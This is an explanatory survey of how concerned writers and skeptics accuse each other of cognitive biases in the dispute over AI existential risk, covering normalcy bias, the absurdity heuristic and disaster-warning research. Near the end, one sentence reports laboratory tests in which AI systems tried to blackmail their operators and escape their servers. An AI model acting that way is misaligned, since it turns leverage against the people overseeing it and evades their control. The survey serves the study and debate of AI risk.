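# Cognitive-bias explanations in the dispute over AI risk

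## What a bias explanation claims, and how both camps came to use them

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or an equally permanent disaster. People who argue about it fall roughly into two camps. Concerned writers think the risk is large enough to demand action now, while skeptics think it is negligible, unfounded or too speculative to guide action. Besides arguing about computers, economics and history, each camp suggests that the other's beliefs come from a cognitive bias, a systematic error in judgment.

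Neither camp is fringe in late 2026. In 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, three leading AI companies, signed a statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton, whose early work on neural networks won a Nobel Prize, has put the chance of doom at 10%, 20% or even 50%, as Morris (2026) reports in *VET*, a study of how Americans talk about AI. Among the skeptics, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the personal computer. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they reject "fast takeoff", a rapid jump from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A group of concerned forecasters replied in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, disputing, among other things, their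 doubts that superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, is meaningful or possible. Morris cites AI's more recent success at finding security flaws that human experts had missed, and at solving old problems in mathematics, as signs that comparing it to earlier technologies understates its pace.

### Three claims in one

The vocabulary of bias comes from the "heuristics and biases" research programme, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman began in the early 1970s. A heuristic is a mental shortcut that usually gives a good enough answer quickly. A bias is the systematic error that often results when someone uses the shortcut where it fails.

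One such shortcut is to start from a number already at hand and adjust it. Someone who guesses the price of a house from the price of the house next door does this, and usually guesses well. Tversky and Kahneman gave people a useless starting number by spinning a wheel of fortune in front of them. They asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below the number the wheel landed on, and then asked for an estimate. The median estimate was 25 among subjects who had seen a low number and 45 among those who had seen 65, according to Yudkowsky's *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks* (2006). Paying subjects for accuracy did not shrink the gap.

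That is good evidence about groups, but nobody can tell from it whether the wheel caused a particular subject to answer 45. That person might have known something about the United Nations. Asking subjects doesn't help much, because those in later experiments of this kind typically denied that the irrelevant number had influenced them.

This matters for bias explanations. A bias explanation is the claim that people hold a belief because of a bias and not because of the evidence. Take the sentence "skeptics dismiss AI risk because of normalcy bias", where normalcy bias is the tendency to disbelieve or play down warnings of disaster. Anyone who says this, and means it as a reason to ignore the skeptics, has made three claims:

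1. The bias is real. People in general make this error, and make it reliably.
2. The bias shaped the beliefs of these particular people.
3. Their belief should therefore be discounted.

Experiments can establish that a bias exists. To show that it shaped particular skeptics' views, you would want more direct evidence, such as a skeptic's estimate of AI risk changing in response to something irrelevant. Even proof that it did wouldn't settle how much to discount those views, because a biased belief can still be true. For example, the plane may really be unsafe even if a man refuses to board it only because he watched a film about a crash last night.

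### The catalogue of 2006

Writers concerned about AI risk got most of their list of biases from one chapter by Eliezer Yudkowsky, then at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in California. He finished a draft in August 2006, and the chapter appeared in 2008 in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a collection edited by Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković. The chapter is about global catastrophic risks in general, including asteroids, engineered viruses, physics accidents and nanotechnology, and it mentions AI only occasionally. Yudkowsky was writing for people who estimate the odds of disasters. He wanted any committee assessing a possible physics catastrophe to include someone who knew how such estimates go wrong.

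The ten headings cover availability (judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind), hindsight bias, "black swans" (rare events so large that they account for most of the variation), the conjunction fallacy, confirmation bias, anchoring, the affect heuristic, scope neglect, overconfidence and bystander apathy. Under most of them, Yudkowsky describes experiments and then applies the results to catastrophes. For example, the section on bystander apathy describes an experiment in which smoke came under the door of a waiting room. Of the people sitting alone, 75% reported it, compared with 10% of those sitting with two actors who pretended not to notice. Yudkowsky suggests that people who hear about a threat to humanity also look around, see that everyone else seems calm, and do nothing.

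Yudkowsky also described errors in his own past thinking about AI. People using the affect heuristic judge the particular qualities of something by their general good or bad feeling about it, so news of a technology's benefits makes them rate its risks as lower. Yudkowsky recalled that he had once expected larger benefits from AI than from any other technology, and that it had given him "not the least anxiety". He had also once put a 90% chance on AI being developed between 2005 and 2025, a forecast he now called "complete gibberish".

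Near the end, Yudkowsky addressed a question people often asked him: if a given existential risk is real, why aren't more people doing something about it? He answered with a list of possible biases. People "may not recall any past extinction events in memory", may have been influenced by films in which somebody saves the world, or may find it easier to feel they have done their bit by giving to some other charity. Later writers turned this passage into a standard reply to disbelief. Yudkowsky himself warned readers against enjoying the accusation of bias too much, and he pointed out that no experimental literature yet existed on the psychology of existential risk in particular. The studies he had were about things like floods, oil-soaked birds and smoky rooms, so applying their results to human extinction was only a reasonable guess.

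In the chapter, Yudkowsky also described two errors that skeptics now attribute to his own camp. One is the conjunction fallacy, judging a detailed story more probable than a less detailed one that it implies. The other is treating fiction as evidence, as he complained journalists do when they cite the *Terminator* films as if they were documentaries.

### The skeptics' turn

Ten years later, on 29 October 2016, the web developer Maciej Cegłowski gave a talk in Zagreb criticizing Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. He put the text on his site, Idle Words, under the same title. Cegłowski begins with a fear he considers legitimate, that the first atomic bomb test might set the atmosphere on fire. Physicists calculated the risk and found a satisfactory margin of safety. They could trust the answer because they understood the laws involved fairly well, and Cegłowski doubts that anyone understands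 minds that well.

Cegłowski then lays out six premises behind Bostrom's argument, from the existence of thinking minds to the claim that an AI would want to improve itself repeatedly. He attacks the argument from both the inside view, which means weighing the arguments on their merits, and the outside view, which means looking at who is arguing and what the whole thing resembles. To illustrate the outside view, he imagines strangers in robes at the front door, announcing that a UFO will arrive in two years. Even if you talked to them for an hour and found no hole in their case, he argues, you would still be right to think they were a cult.

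The inside half of the talk contains eleven arguments on the substance, some of them joking. In one, Cegłowski argues that intelligence does not automatically give control, since Stephen Hawking could not have talked a cat into a carrier. The outside half contains the psychological arguments. "Enormous numbers multiplied by tiny probabilities are the hallmark of AI alarmism," Cegłowski says. He calls the belief a religion for people who would never join one, and distrusts anyone who reaches "preposterous conclusions from a long chain of abstract reasoning" and feels sure of them. He also wonders whether very smart people are especially open to this sort of conversion.

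These charges are looser than the textbook ones. The remark about enormous numbers resembles the complaint philosophers call Pascal's mugging, in which a tiny probability of an enormous payoff dictates what to do, and the remark about long chains resembles the conjunction fallacy. Cegłowski names neither and cites no experiments. But he is unusually frank about the last step of a bias explanation. He says that even a listener who finds the arguments persuasive should hesitate because of how the movement looks from outside, which means discounting the arguments without refuting them. Matthew Gray replied for Yudkowsky's institute, by then renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017). Gray rightly addressed the arguments themselves separately from the shape of the discussion.

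The psychologist Steven Pinker, a skeptic of AI risk, tied the charge more closely to research on bias in *Enlightenment Now* (2018) and in a newspaper essay adapted from it. He writes that people are bad at small probabilities and play out scenarios in their heads instead: "If two scenarios are equally imaginable, they may be considered equally probable." A science-fiction plot can then worry people as much as a genuine hazard. In his view, the numbers experts put on very unlikely disasters mostly reflect their personal confidence and "tend to be inflated by the Availability and Negativity biases". Pinker compares the fear of AI to the fear that computers would fail at the turn of the millennium. He also gives reasons for thinking the AI scenarios incoherent, and he grants that emotions are irrelevant if the risks are real.

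### Both habits since

By 2021 concerned writers were aiming their explanations at skeptics in particular. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, sorts skeptics by their failings. Some are not experts (he gives web developers as an example and cites Cegłowski's talk), some are experts in the wrong field, and some have a financial interest in AI. He adds that most people, including AI researchers, suffer from optimism bias and confirmation bias, which make them "underappreciate AI Risk". He defines both biases but offers no test of whether AI researchers show them when they think about AI. His remarks on money are a different kind of charge, because stock options that depend on fast progress give a researcher a motive rather than a mental shortcut. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in a longer *AI Risk Skepticism*, promise to classify skeptical arguments "by the type of mistaken thinking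 involved", but many of the types are positions one could hold for good or bad reasons, such as the view that other problems deserve priority.

The most complete version for a general audience is *The difficult psychology of existential risk*, by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development. It dates from about 2023 and was still online in January 2026. It attributes disbelief to normalcy bias, availability, cognitive dissonance and the denial of death, among other causes. After describing how people ignore warnings of tornadoes and epidemics, it adds, "This is currently happening with AI." The only support for that claim is the resemblance between the cases. It later quotes Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, on why he came to the worry late. He said that ego, and the wish to feel good about your work, make it very hard to admit that what you have spent decades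 on may be dangerous. This is better evidence because Bengio is describing his own beliefs, though a memory of one's motives is weak evidence too.

The clearest example of the 2006 chapter's influence is *Normalcy bias*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many writers concerned about AI risk publish. It repeats, nearly word for word, Yudkowsky's remark that a society used to small hazards treats them as an upper bound on how large a hazard can be. The chapter made that point under availability, and "normalcy bias" was not among its ten headings.

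Skeptics also use bias explanations. In 2025 the computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, traced the concern to subcultures that thought it worth spending heavily to prevent an "exceedingly rare" event if the event was bad enough. That reasoning resembles Pascal's mugging, but Newport goes on to describe a different error. He thinks some people had obsessed over rogue AI for so long that, when ChatGPT arrived, they could not help taking it as proof that their warnings were right. In his account, they began to treat a hypothetical as a certainty and to see themselves as potential saviors of humanity. A year later, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, he complained of "sci-fi scenarios". He meant that the scenarios are unrealistic, because he thinks scaling up language models won't be nearly enough to bring them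 about, whereas Pinker's point about imagination is a claim about how people estimate probabilities.

El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, also mentions science fiction, and explains the concern as an "ideological distraction" from corporate power, inflated by a financial bubble. This explanation is about whose interests a belief serves and doesn't require a cognitive bias. On the facts, El Louadi argued that nobody had observed sustained self-improvement in AI by November 2025. Seven months later, Morris described leading laboratories openly using AI to speed up AI research, with results already visible in coding tools. This weakens El Louadi's factual argument but doesn't settle how far the process can go.

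Two recent magazine pieces show that the older form is still in use. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) asks why so many people are always convinced that technology is about to destroy civilization, while granting that each prediction needs its own evaluation. Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) again recommends Cegłowski's talk and quotes his line that AI risk is "completely inaccessible to experiment", but leaves out the rest of his sentence, "given our current technology". The omission matters because experiments have since been done, whatever they prove about extinction. *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares to their 2025 book, describes laboratory tests in which AI systems tried to blackmail their operators and escape their servers.

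Morris criticizes both camps and cites a different cognitive bias against each. She writes that people are bad at understanding exponential growth, so accounts of AI as an ordinary technology may leave the public unprepared. She adds that stories of AI doom may lead the public to give too much weight to very unlikely events.

Concerned writers make half of the six main charges. Their last two are the absurdity heuristic, which means rejecting a claim because it sounds unlike anything familiar, and scope insensitivity, also called scope neglect.

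| Charge | Who makes it | Against whom | Alleged error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalcy bias | Concerned writers, such as PauseAI | Skeptics and the unworried public | Disbelieving or playing down a warning of disaster |
| Absurdity heuristic | Concerned writers | People who laugh the idea off | Treating strangeness as evidence of falsehood |
| Scope insensitivity | Concerned writers, such as Yudkowsky | People who hear of the risk and do little | Valuing a harm almost the same however many it affects |
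| Availability heuristic, fed by science fiction | Skeptics, such as Pinker | Concerned writers and their audience | Judging a disaster likely because it is easy to picture |
| Pascal's mugging | Skeptics, such as Cegłowski, in substance | Concerned writers | Letting a tiny probability of an enormous payoff dictate action |
| Conjunction fallacy | Skeptics, such as Michael Shermer, in substance | Concerned writers | Finding a detailed story more probable than a vaguer one it implies |

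Shermer, the founder of the Skeptics Society, objected that doomsday scenarios "involve a long sequence of if-then contingencies", a remark that Yampolskiy quotes. This is an argument about the scenarios, and it becomes a charge of bias only if somebody shows that concerned writers have added up the contingencies wrongly. Scope insensitivity and Pascal's mugging differ from the other four in another way, since neither has to involve a mistaken probability. Two people can agree that the chance of catastrophe is 1% and still accuse each other of these errors, because they disagree about how much a 1% chance of losing everyone should count.

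## Normalcy bias and the lack of a precedent

People who accuse AI-risk skeptics of normalcy bias mean that the skeptics put the chance of disaster too low because life has always gone on as usual. The term comes from research on floods, fires and storms, where it has two meanings. The sociologist Thomas Drabek, in *Human System Responses to Disaster* (1986), an inventory of field research, reported that people first respond to a disaster warning with disbelief. The psychologists Haim Omer and Nahman Alon, in *The Continuity Principle* (1994), defined normalcy bias as "underestimating the probability of disaster, or the disruption involved in it". Researchers can observe disbelief directly, but to show that people underestimated a disaster, they also need to know what the right estimate was.

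After a flood, researchers have at least a rough idea of how great the danger was. They have no agreed estimate of the danger from AI, and this causes most of the difficulty in attributing doubts about AI risk to normalcy bias.

### The 80% figure

PauseAI says that about 80% of people show symptoms of normalcy bias during disasters. It also quotes from Gizmodo's *The frozen calm of normalcy bias*, a popular 2013 article that other writers cite for the same statistic. But Gizmodo's figure is "about 70%", and the article cites no study for it, only listing four publications at the end, including *Time* magazine.

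The number probably comes from a *Time* article by the journalist Amanda Ripley (2005), *How to Get Out Alive*, which sorts people caught in disasters into three groups. About 10–15% stay calm and act quickly, another 15% or less weep, scream or get in the way, and the "vast majority" do very little. Subtracting the two smaller groups from 100% leaves 70% if each is 15%, or 80% if each is 10%. This derivation is a guess, since neither article shows the arithmetic, but Gizmodo repeats the 10–15% for each of the smaller groups.

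Ripley cites the psychologist John Leach on the passive majority. Leach's *Why people 'freeze' in an emergency* (2004) analyzed witness testimony, survivor debriefings and official inquiries into shipwrecks and aircraft emergencies. Its abstract reports that witnesses often mentioned freezing, but doesn't say how many people froze. *When Disaster Strikes* (Robinson and Higgins, 2012) says that 65–80% of victims become indecisive and act in a stunned way, and credits an earlier book by Leach. A similar split goes back at least to *Individual reactions to community disaster* (1951), by the psychiatrist J. S. Tyhurst. According to *Military Psychiatry and Disasters* (Jones, Harris and colleagues), Tyhurst found that 12–25% of people acted effectively, 60–75% were dazed and 10–25% were highly agitated.

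These figures are for people already inside a disaster, in what Jones and colleagues call the "impact period", after the threat has become real and before rescuers arrive. Someone sitting motionless in a burning plane may be barely able to think, which is different from weighing a warning and judging it unlikely. In *Survival psychology*, Leach (2011) describes tests in which even experienced parachutists had impaired working memory shortly before a jump, and he suggests that such impairments explain why people freeze. PauseAI applies a number for this paralysis to doubts about a forecast.

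The figure is disputed even as an estimate of paralysis. *Victim Responses to Disaster*, a teaching text for a course on the sociology of disasters, treats the dazed and helpless victim as a myth and, citing Drabek, puts the share of dazed victims below 15% even in the worst cases studied. *Common misconceptions about disaster* (2019) allows for 15–30% in the worst cases. *Common Misconceptions about Disasters* (Auf der Heide, 2004) reports that 59% of the uninjured victims interviewed after a 1979 tornado in Wichita Falls, Texas, had helped somebody else within minutes of the tornado. Some of the disagreement may be about timing. Leach finds paralysis most common during and just after a sudden impact, and a person who freezes for a minute can spend the next hour digging out neighbors. None of these sources supports the claim that 80% of people disbelieve warnings.

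### How people respond to warnings

There is better evidence on warnings themselves. In *The social psychology of public response to warnings*, the sociologists Mileti and Peek (2000) reviewed decades of it for the case of a nuclear accident. They describe how people hear a warning, attach a meaning to it, decide whether to believe it and whether it applies to them, then choose what to do and do it. People repeat this process with each new message and rarely act on the first one. Between messages, they call relatives, turn on the radio and check whether the neighbors are packing.

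Researchers call this checking "milling". When officials tell people to leave ahead of a hurricane or flood, most people consult four or more sources before deciding, according to a 2001 study by Drabek that Ripley cites. On 11 September 2001, at least 70% of the survivors of the World Trade Center spoke with others before trying to get out, and the average wait was six minutes. Gizmodo explains milling as a search for comfort, in which people keep asking until somebody tells them that everything is fine. PauseAI quotes that explanation with approval. Mileti and Peek instead see milling as an attempt to confirm the warning, and they say that what people do next depends heavily on how good the warning was.

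A good warning, on their account, is consistent, comes from sources you trust, describes the hazard and how it could hurt you, says where and when, and tells you what to do. For example, it should explain that rising pressure at a plant could cause an explosion and that the wind would then carry radioactive material like a cloud, rather than just announce that the material might escape. People tend to play down the danger when a warning is vague or conflicting, and Auf der Heide writes that they seize on any vagueness that lets them do so.

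They also compare the warning with what they can see. In 1976 a flash flood killed 146 people in Big Thompson Canyon, Colorado. At the lower end of the canyon, where the danger was greatest, it wasn't raining, and people there didn't believe the warnings. The same check worked better in Grand Island, Nebraska, where residents had heard so many sirens that they usually took one as a signal to go and look at the sky. On 3 June 1980 the sky looked unusually threatening, and they took the sirens seriously. Six tornadoes flattened a fifth of the town that evening, but only five people died.

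People erred the other way at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, where a reactor partly melted down in March 1979. Over ten times as many people evacuated as officials had advised to leave, and 83% of those who left gave confusing and conflicting information as a reason. The reactor released little radiation, so in hindsight most of them could have stayed at home, but leaving was not foolish when the authorities kept contradicting one another. Auf der Heide notes that people sometimes assume the worst when a technological threat is unfamiliar or invisible and the warnings are vague or inconsistent. Mileti and Peek mention that people who knew somebody at the company that ran the plant were less likely to leave. They may have been better informed, or they may have trusted a friend too much, and the correlation alone is not enough to tell which.

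By these standards, most public warnings about AI are poor. The 2023 statement on extinction had impressive signatories, but it gave no mechanism, no date, and nothing for an ordinary reader to do. Longer arguments supply a mechanism, but other experts publicly contradict them. People usually disregard vague and conflicting warnings, so a reader's indifference to these can be explained without a special bias about AI. It isn't even clear that the research would lead us to expect indifference. People overreacted to the reactor, and advanced AI is more like a reactor than a river because it is unfamiliar and mostly invisible.

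### Past floods and calm neighbors

Two narrower findings fit the concerned writers' argument better than the 80% figure does. The geographer Robert Kates studied how people who live and work on flood plains think about floods, and Yudkowsky's 2006 chapter quotes his conclusion that they are "very much prisoners of their experience". The floods they remember set an upper limit on the losses they think worth worrying about. Yudkowsky also cites later work on dams and levees. These stop small floods, so people feel safe and take fewer precautions, and the rare flood that gets through does so much damage that average yearly losses rise.

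A good record can mislead people about AI in the same way. Software has failed many times and engineers have fixed it each time, so people may come to treat the worst failure so far as the worst one possible. AI differs from floods, though, in how well the larger risk can be estimated. A hydrologist can use data on river levels and rainfall to estimate how much rarer a flood of twice the size will be, but nobody has data that would support a similar extrapolation from a chatbot's mistakes to human extinction. Concerned writers can fairly say that past failures don't limit how bad future ones could be, but they need a separate argument about what AI systems will be able to do to show how bad the next one might be.

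The other finding comes from the smoky waiting room in Yudkowsky's chapter, an experiment that Bibb Latané and John Darley published as *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968). Of the students who sat alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with 10% of those who sat with two calm actors. Latané and Darley also tested groups of three real subjects, and someone reported the smoke in only 38% of those groups. If each of the three had acted independently and been as likely to report it as a student sitting alone, someone would have done so in about 98% of the groups (1 − 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25).

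Latané and Darley concluded that each person took the others' calm as information, while the others were doing the same. The students who stayed put told the experimenters they had thought the smoke was steam or air-conditioning vapor. Two suggested it was a "truth gas" meant to make them answer honestly.

Yudkowsky based his essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) on this experiment. Artificial general intelligence means AI that can match people across most intellectual work. He argues that a fire alarm is quite weak evidence of a fire, weaker than smoke coming from under a door, but that it creates common knowledge. Everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so anyone can walk out without looking foolish. Yudkowsky says nothing will do this for AI. However far the technology advances, he argues, there will be no agreed moment at which worrying becomes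 respectable, and people who wait for one will wait until it is too late to act.

This is a plausible explanation of why people who are privately uneasy say nothing, though it was more plausible in 2017 than it is now. Since 2023 the heads of the largest AI companies have said publicly that their technology could kill everyone, so uneasy people no longer see everyone around them acting calm. A concerned writer could answer that these executives kept building the technology, and that onlookers may pay more attention to that than to a signed statement.

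The experiment is also awkward to use as evidence that skeptics are wrong, because there was no fire. Psychologists were piping in the smoke to see how people would react, so the students who decided it was nothing to worry about were right, and the two who guessed it was truth gas were close. The group still influenced the students, but that influence can also work in the other direction, since a newcomer to an office full of people who expect catastrophe will take their alarm as information.

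### From a siren to a forecast

Normalcy bias entered the AI debate partly as an argument against opponents. A post on the forum LessWrong, *[LINK] Normalcy bias*, introduced it as "a useful bias to quote" in discussions of the forum's subjects. The definition can also change when people bring the term into the debate. In a series on biases in judging extinction risks, Forrest Landry and Remmelt Ellen describe it as refusing to plan for, or react to, a disaster that has never happened before. On that definition, anyone who thinks an unprecedented disaster, such as an alien invasion, is too unlikely to plan for has the bias, whether they are right or wrong.

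The disaster researchers' definition is harder to satisfy, because it requires showing that the estimate was too low. This is fairly easy with a tornado. Tornadoes are common enough to count, meteorologists largely agree on the signs, and the outcome is known by the next morning. With AI, the size of the danger is in dispute, and showing that skeptics underestimate it would require already having settled the dispute that the charge of bias was supposed to help with.

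PauseAI's best example avoids some of these problems. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer who had worked on the space shuttle's booster rockets, fought to stop the launch of *Challenger* in January 1986 because he expected the seals to fail. Managers overruled him, the seals failed and seven astronauts died. This resembles the AI dispute more than a tornado does, since well-informed people disagreed in advance about how a technology would behave. But Boisjoly was worried about a specific part and had evidence in the form of damaged seals from earlier flights. PauseAI also chose the case knowing how it ended. To find out how often managers who overrule a worried engineer are underestimating the danger, one would also have to count the flights that went ahead despite objections and returned safely.

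The charge of normalcy bias fits some people better than others. A man who laughs at the claim that AI might end the world and changes the subject does resemble a resident who hears a siren and carries on with dinner, although he may be dismissing the claim because it sounds strange, which is a different error. Narayanan and Kapoor have published a long argument that others can check. They may be wrong, but they aren't delaying a response to the warning. To show that normalcy bias keeps their estimates of the risk low, you would want to see those estimates stay the same after the appearance of evidence that their own argument treats as important.

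### Base rates and the missing precedent

Some disaster researchers find disbelief understandable. Michael Lindell, who studied evacuations at Texas A&M University, told Ripley that most people go through life without a disaster, so the "most reasonable reaction" when something bad happens is to think that it can't be happening. Robinson and Higgins write that past false alarms lead people "quite rationally" to doubt the next one. As an example of the danger, they cite a 1990 chemical fire in Ephrata, Pennsylvania, where 82% of those involved failed to evacuate because earlier experience had taught them that such fires wouldn't affect them. Some later said they had been close enough to get burn holes in their jackets.

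Lindell is describing the use of a base rate, which is how often events of a given kind have happened in the past. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* is the most careful defense of applying this reasoning to AI. They expect AI's effects to be as large as electricity's, but also as gradual. Factory owners took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors because they had to redesign their buildings and working methods around them. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that organizations will adopt AI at a similar pace, most slowly where mistakes are dangerous, and that this leaves time to find faults and write rules. They class catastrophe from AI pursuing the wrong goals as a speculative risk, meaning that we don't yet know whether the true risk is above zero. They still want governments to prepare, mainly by making society more resilient to many kinds of shocks, so they don't fit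 Landry and Ellen's definition either.

This is a reasoned position, and calling it normalcy bias doesn't answer it, but it has weak points. Forecasts that assumed steady progress in AI have often proved too slow, although a faster pace doesn't by itself imply extinction. The levee finding is also a problem, since a society that fixes every small failure may stop preparing for a large one. And although a low base rate justifies a low estimate, precautions can still be sensible, just as it makes sense to go down to the basement when a siren sounds even if only one siren in fifty means a tornado.

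The deepest disagreement is over which past cases to compare AI with. Technologies such as electricity and the personal computer never came close to wiping out humanity, but existing species have fared much worse when a more capable one arrived. A base rate is only as reliable as the choice of comparison class, and the two camps disagree about AI because they would choose different classes.

Concerned writers also make the more general objection that nobody could ever have observed the extinction of their own species. "The end of times has been predicted by many people," PauseAI concedes, and all of them have been wrong so far, but the record would look like this whether the danger had been large or small. *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), by Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, develops a version of this argument for natural disasters such as asteroid impacts. It argues that estimates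 based on the past will be too low for any event that would have left nobody to make them.

Suppose that on each of 1,000 planets a species makes ten inventions, and that each invention has a 10% chance of wiping the species out. The chance of surviving all ten is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so roughly 349 species are left. On another 1,000 planets the same inventions are harmless and every species survives. Historians on every planet that is still inhabited will find ten inventions and no extinctions in their archives, so they can't tell from the archives which kind of planet they live on.

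The survivors have still learned something. Of the 1,349 surviving species, 1,000 live on safe planets, so a historian who began with even odds could now put the chance of living on one at 74%. *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), by the philosopher Teruji Thomas, defends the view that survival counts as evidence. If Thomas is right, the record skeptics cite is some evidence of safety, but weaker than it seems. Ten survivals in a row raise the estimate only from 50% to 74% in this example, because the other 349 species got through ten dangerous inventions by luck.

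Even if Thomas is wrong, the objection applies only to events that would have left nobody to remember them. Survivors can still observe smaller disasters and near misses, so a skeptic may fairly ask how many of those AI has caused and how bad they were. No other technology has a precedent for wiping out humanity either. Nobody could have seen telescopes do it, but that is no reason to fear telescopes. Writers concerned about AI therefore have to explain what an AI system could do that a telescope can't.

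## The absurdity heuristic

When concerned writers describe what an AI system might do, many people find the description ridiculous and stop listening. Concerned writers often blame the absurdity heuristic, the habit of rejecting whatever sounds too strange. The term comes from a blog post, Yudkowsky's *Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias* (2007), though it sounds like the name of a laboratory finding. It was not among the ten headings of his 2006 chapter. "If there is an absurdity heuristic," he wrote tentatively, it would seem to be the mirror image of representativeness, a heuristic that psychologists had already studied.

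### Similarity as a guide to probability

People who use the representativeness heuristic judge how likely something is to belong to a category by how much it resembles that category. Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under uncertainty*, gave the example of Steve, whom a former neighbor describes as shy, helpful, tidy and fond of detail. Steve sounds like a librarian. Subjects asked about people like him ranked the possible jobs in exactly the same order by probability as by similarity. But there are far more farmers than librarians, and some farmers are shy and tidy.

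To test this, Tversky and Kahneman told some subjects that a personality sketch came from a group of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and told others that the group had 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. For any sketch, the odds that it describes an engineer should be 5.44 times as high in the first case (7/3 squared), but both sets of subjects gave essentially the same answers. Without a sketch, they correctly said 70% and 30%. When the sketch gave no clue to the man's profession, saying only that he was 30, married and liked by his colleagues, they said 50% whatever the make-up of the group. Kahneman and Tversky reported in *On the Psychology of Prediction* that sophisticated subjects also predicted by representativeness.

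The absurdity heuristic may be only the low end of representativeness, since Tversky and Kahneman already say that people judge a probability to be low when the resemblance is poor. Yudkowsky thought the mind might have a separate mechanism for detecting absurdity, and that people might be especially alert to absurdity when it could mean a trick, but he cited no experiments for either idea. You might shrug if a friend said he had seen a little blue man in the street, but not if he planned to jump off a cliff because he expected a little blue man to catch him. If people do react this way, those who warn about AI should expect a harsher reception than those who only speculate about it, because the people giving warnings also ask for money and laws.

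The nearest experimental evidence came later. In *Possibility judgments may depend on assessments of similarity to known events*, Goulding and Friedman (2021) gave American adults a list of 80 events that ranged from eating an apple to eating lightning for dinner. Of the 120 people in the analysis, 56 rated whether each event could ever happen, and 64 rated whether they had heard of it, or something like it, happening. The two groups' average ratings correlated at 0.92, where 1 would be a perfect match. Much of that was inevitable, because people haven't heard of impossible events happening. Among the 18 events that were neither clearly familiar nor clearly impossible, the correlation was 0.61. Goulding and Friedman call this preliminary. They compared averages across many people, so they can't tell whether any one person judged an event impossible because they remembered nothing like it.

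Adults are also fairly open-minded about what is possible. In their review *Denying the possible*, Goulding, Shtulman and colleagues (2026) report that young children mostly say nobody could keep a zebra as a pet or drink onion juice. Adults accept these as possible about as readily as washing a car, and they often accept brain transplants and journeys across the Milky Way too. A skeptic who calls AI catastrophe absurd therefore probably means that it is extremely unlikely, not that it is impossible.

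Research on representativeness also helps to distinguish this charge from that of normalcy bias. Someone who doubts that AI will end the world because no earlier machine has done so is using a base rate, while someone who rejects the claim because it sounds like a film is judging by similarity, which led Tversky and Kahneman's subjects to ignore base rates.

### When the shortcut fails

Yudkowsky calls dismissing claims that sound absurd a heuristic because most such claims are false. He gives three conditions under which it becomes a bias.

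1. People know the underlying laws, but go by appearances anyway. Nearly everything you let go of falls, so an object that rises sounds absurd. But a cubic meter of helium weighs about 0.2 kg and the air it displaces weighs about 1.2 kg, so anyone who understands buoyancy can calculate that a helium balloon will go up. The calculation should win.
2. People have other abstract information, such as statistics, and ignore it because the conclusion sounds silly. Yudkowsky's example is research that, on his reading, finds no net benefit from extra spending on medicine. Many people reject it because medicine obviously cures.
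3. Appearances change too much over the period in question to be any guide. Yudkowsky thinks this is usually true of forecasts fifty years ahead.

Yudkowsky's historical example is the radio pioneer Lee de Forest, whom prosecutors accused of fraud in 1913 for selling shares in his Radio Telephone Company. De Forest had told newspapers that the human voice could be sent across the Atlantic "before many years", and prosecutors called such statements "absurd and deliberately misleading". Engineers sent speech from Virginia to Paris in 1915. In a follow-up post, whose argument is summarized in *Why is the Future So Absurd?*, Yudkowsky argued that hindsight hides how often absurd-sounding predictions come true, because past changes look obvious to us, as if history had been heading toward the present all along.

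The balloon is a poor model for AI risk, because we have no theory of minds comparable to the law of buoyancy and so can't check our first impression by calculation. But Yudkowsky's point about long-range forecasts applies. If the world of 2070 will look absurd to us whatever happens, then the strangeness of a prediction about it is only weak evidence against it, though the prediction still needs evidence in its favor.

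Later writers used the term less carefully. In *Thinking About the Future*, a magazine article on the "singularity" (roughly, the arrival of AI far smarter than humans), Michael Anissimov and Roko Mijic wrote that many people reject the idea "because it sounds silly". They defined absurdity bias as rejecting an idea on a gut reaction "even though the evidence supports it", and compared people who do this to Americans who can't accept that they descend from monkeys. Biologists have the evidence for evolution, but the two camps in the AI dispute disagree about the evidence itself. On this definition, the charge of absurdity bias is therefore circular in the same way as the charge of normalcy bias.

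### Worse than saying "I don't know"?

Yudkowsky also wrote that over the last few centuries the absurdity heuristic has "done worse than maximum entropy", meaning worse than giving every possible answer the same probability, such as 50% on a yes-or-no question.

A commenter on the post doubted this, because the absurdities we remember are the ones that came true, which makes them a "highly self-selected sample". Goulding and colleagues mention people who wrongly denied that radio signals could cross oceans or that flying machines could leave the ground, but also inventors who wasted their time on perpetual motion and alchemists who spent centuries trying to make gold. Cegłowski points out on Idle Words that physicists can now turn base metals into gold, although it comes out radioactive, so even alchemy is an awkward example. Still, anyone in the seventeenth century who refused to invest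 in alchemy because it seemed absurd would have avoided losing money.

The same commenter recalled a list of predictions from 1900, perhaps half of which had come true or nearly so. That doesn't settle how often absurd-sounding predictions come true, because whoever wrote the list presumably thought the predictions likely. You would need a list of predictions that people called absurd at the time, with a record of how each turned out, and nobody in the discussion had one.

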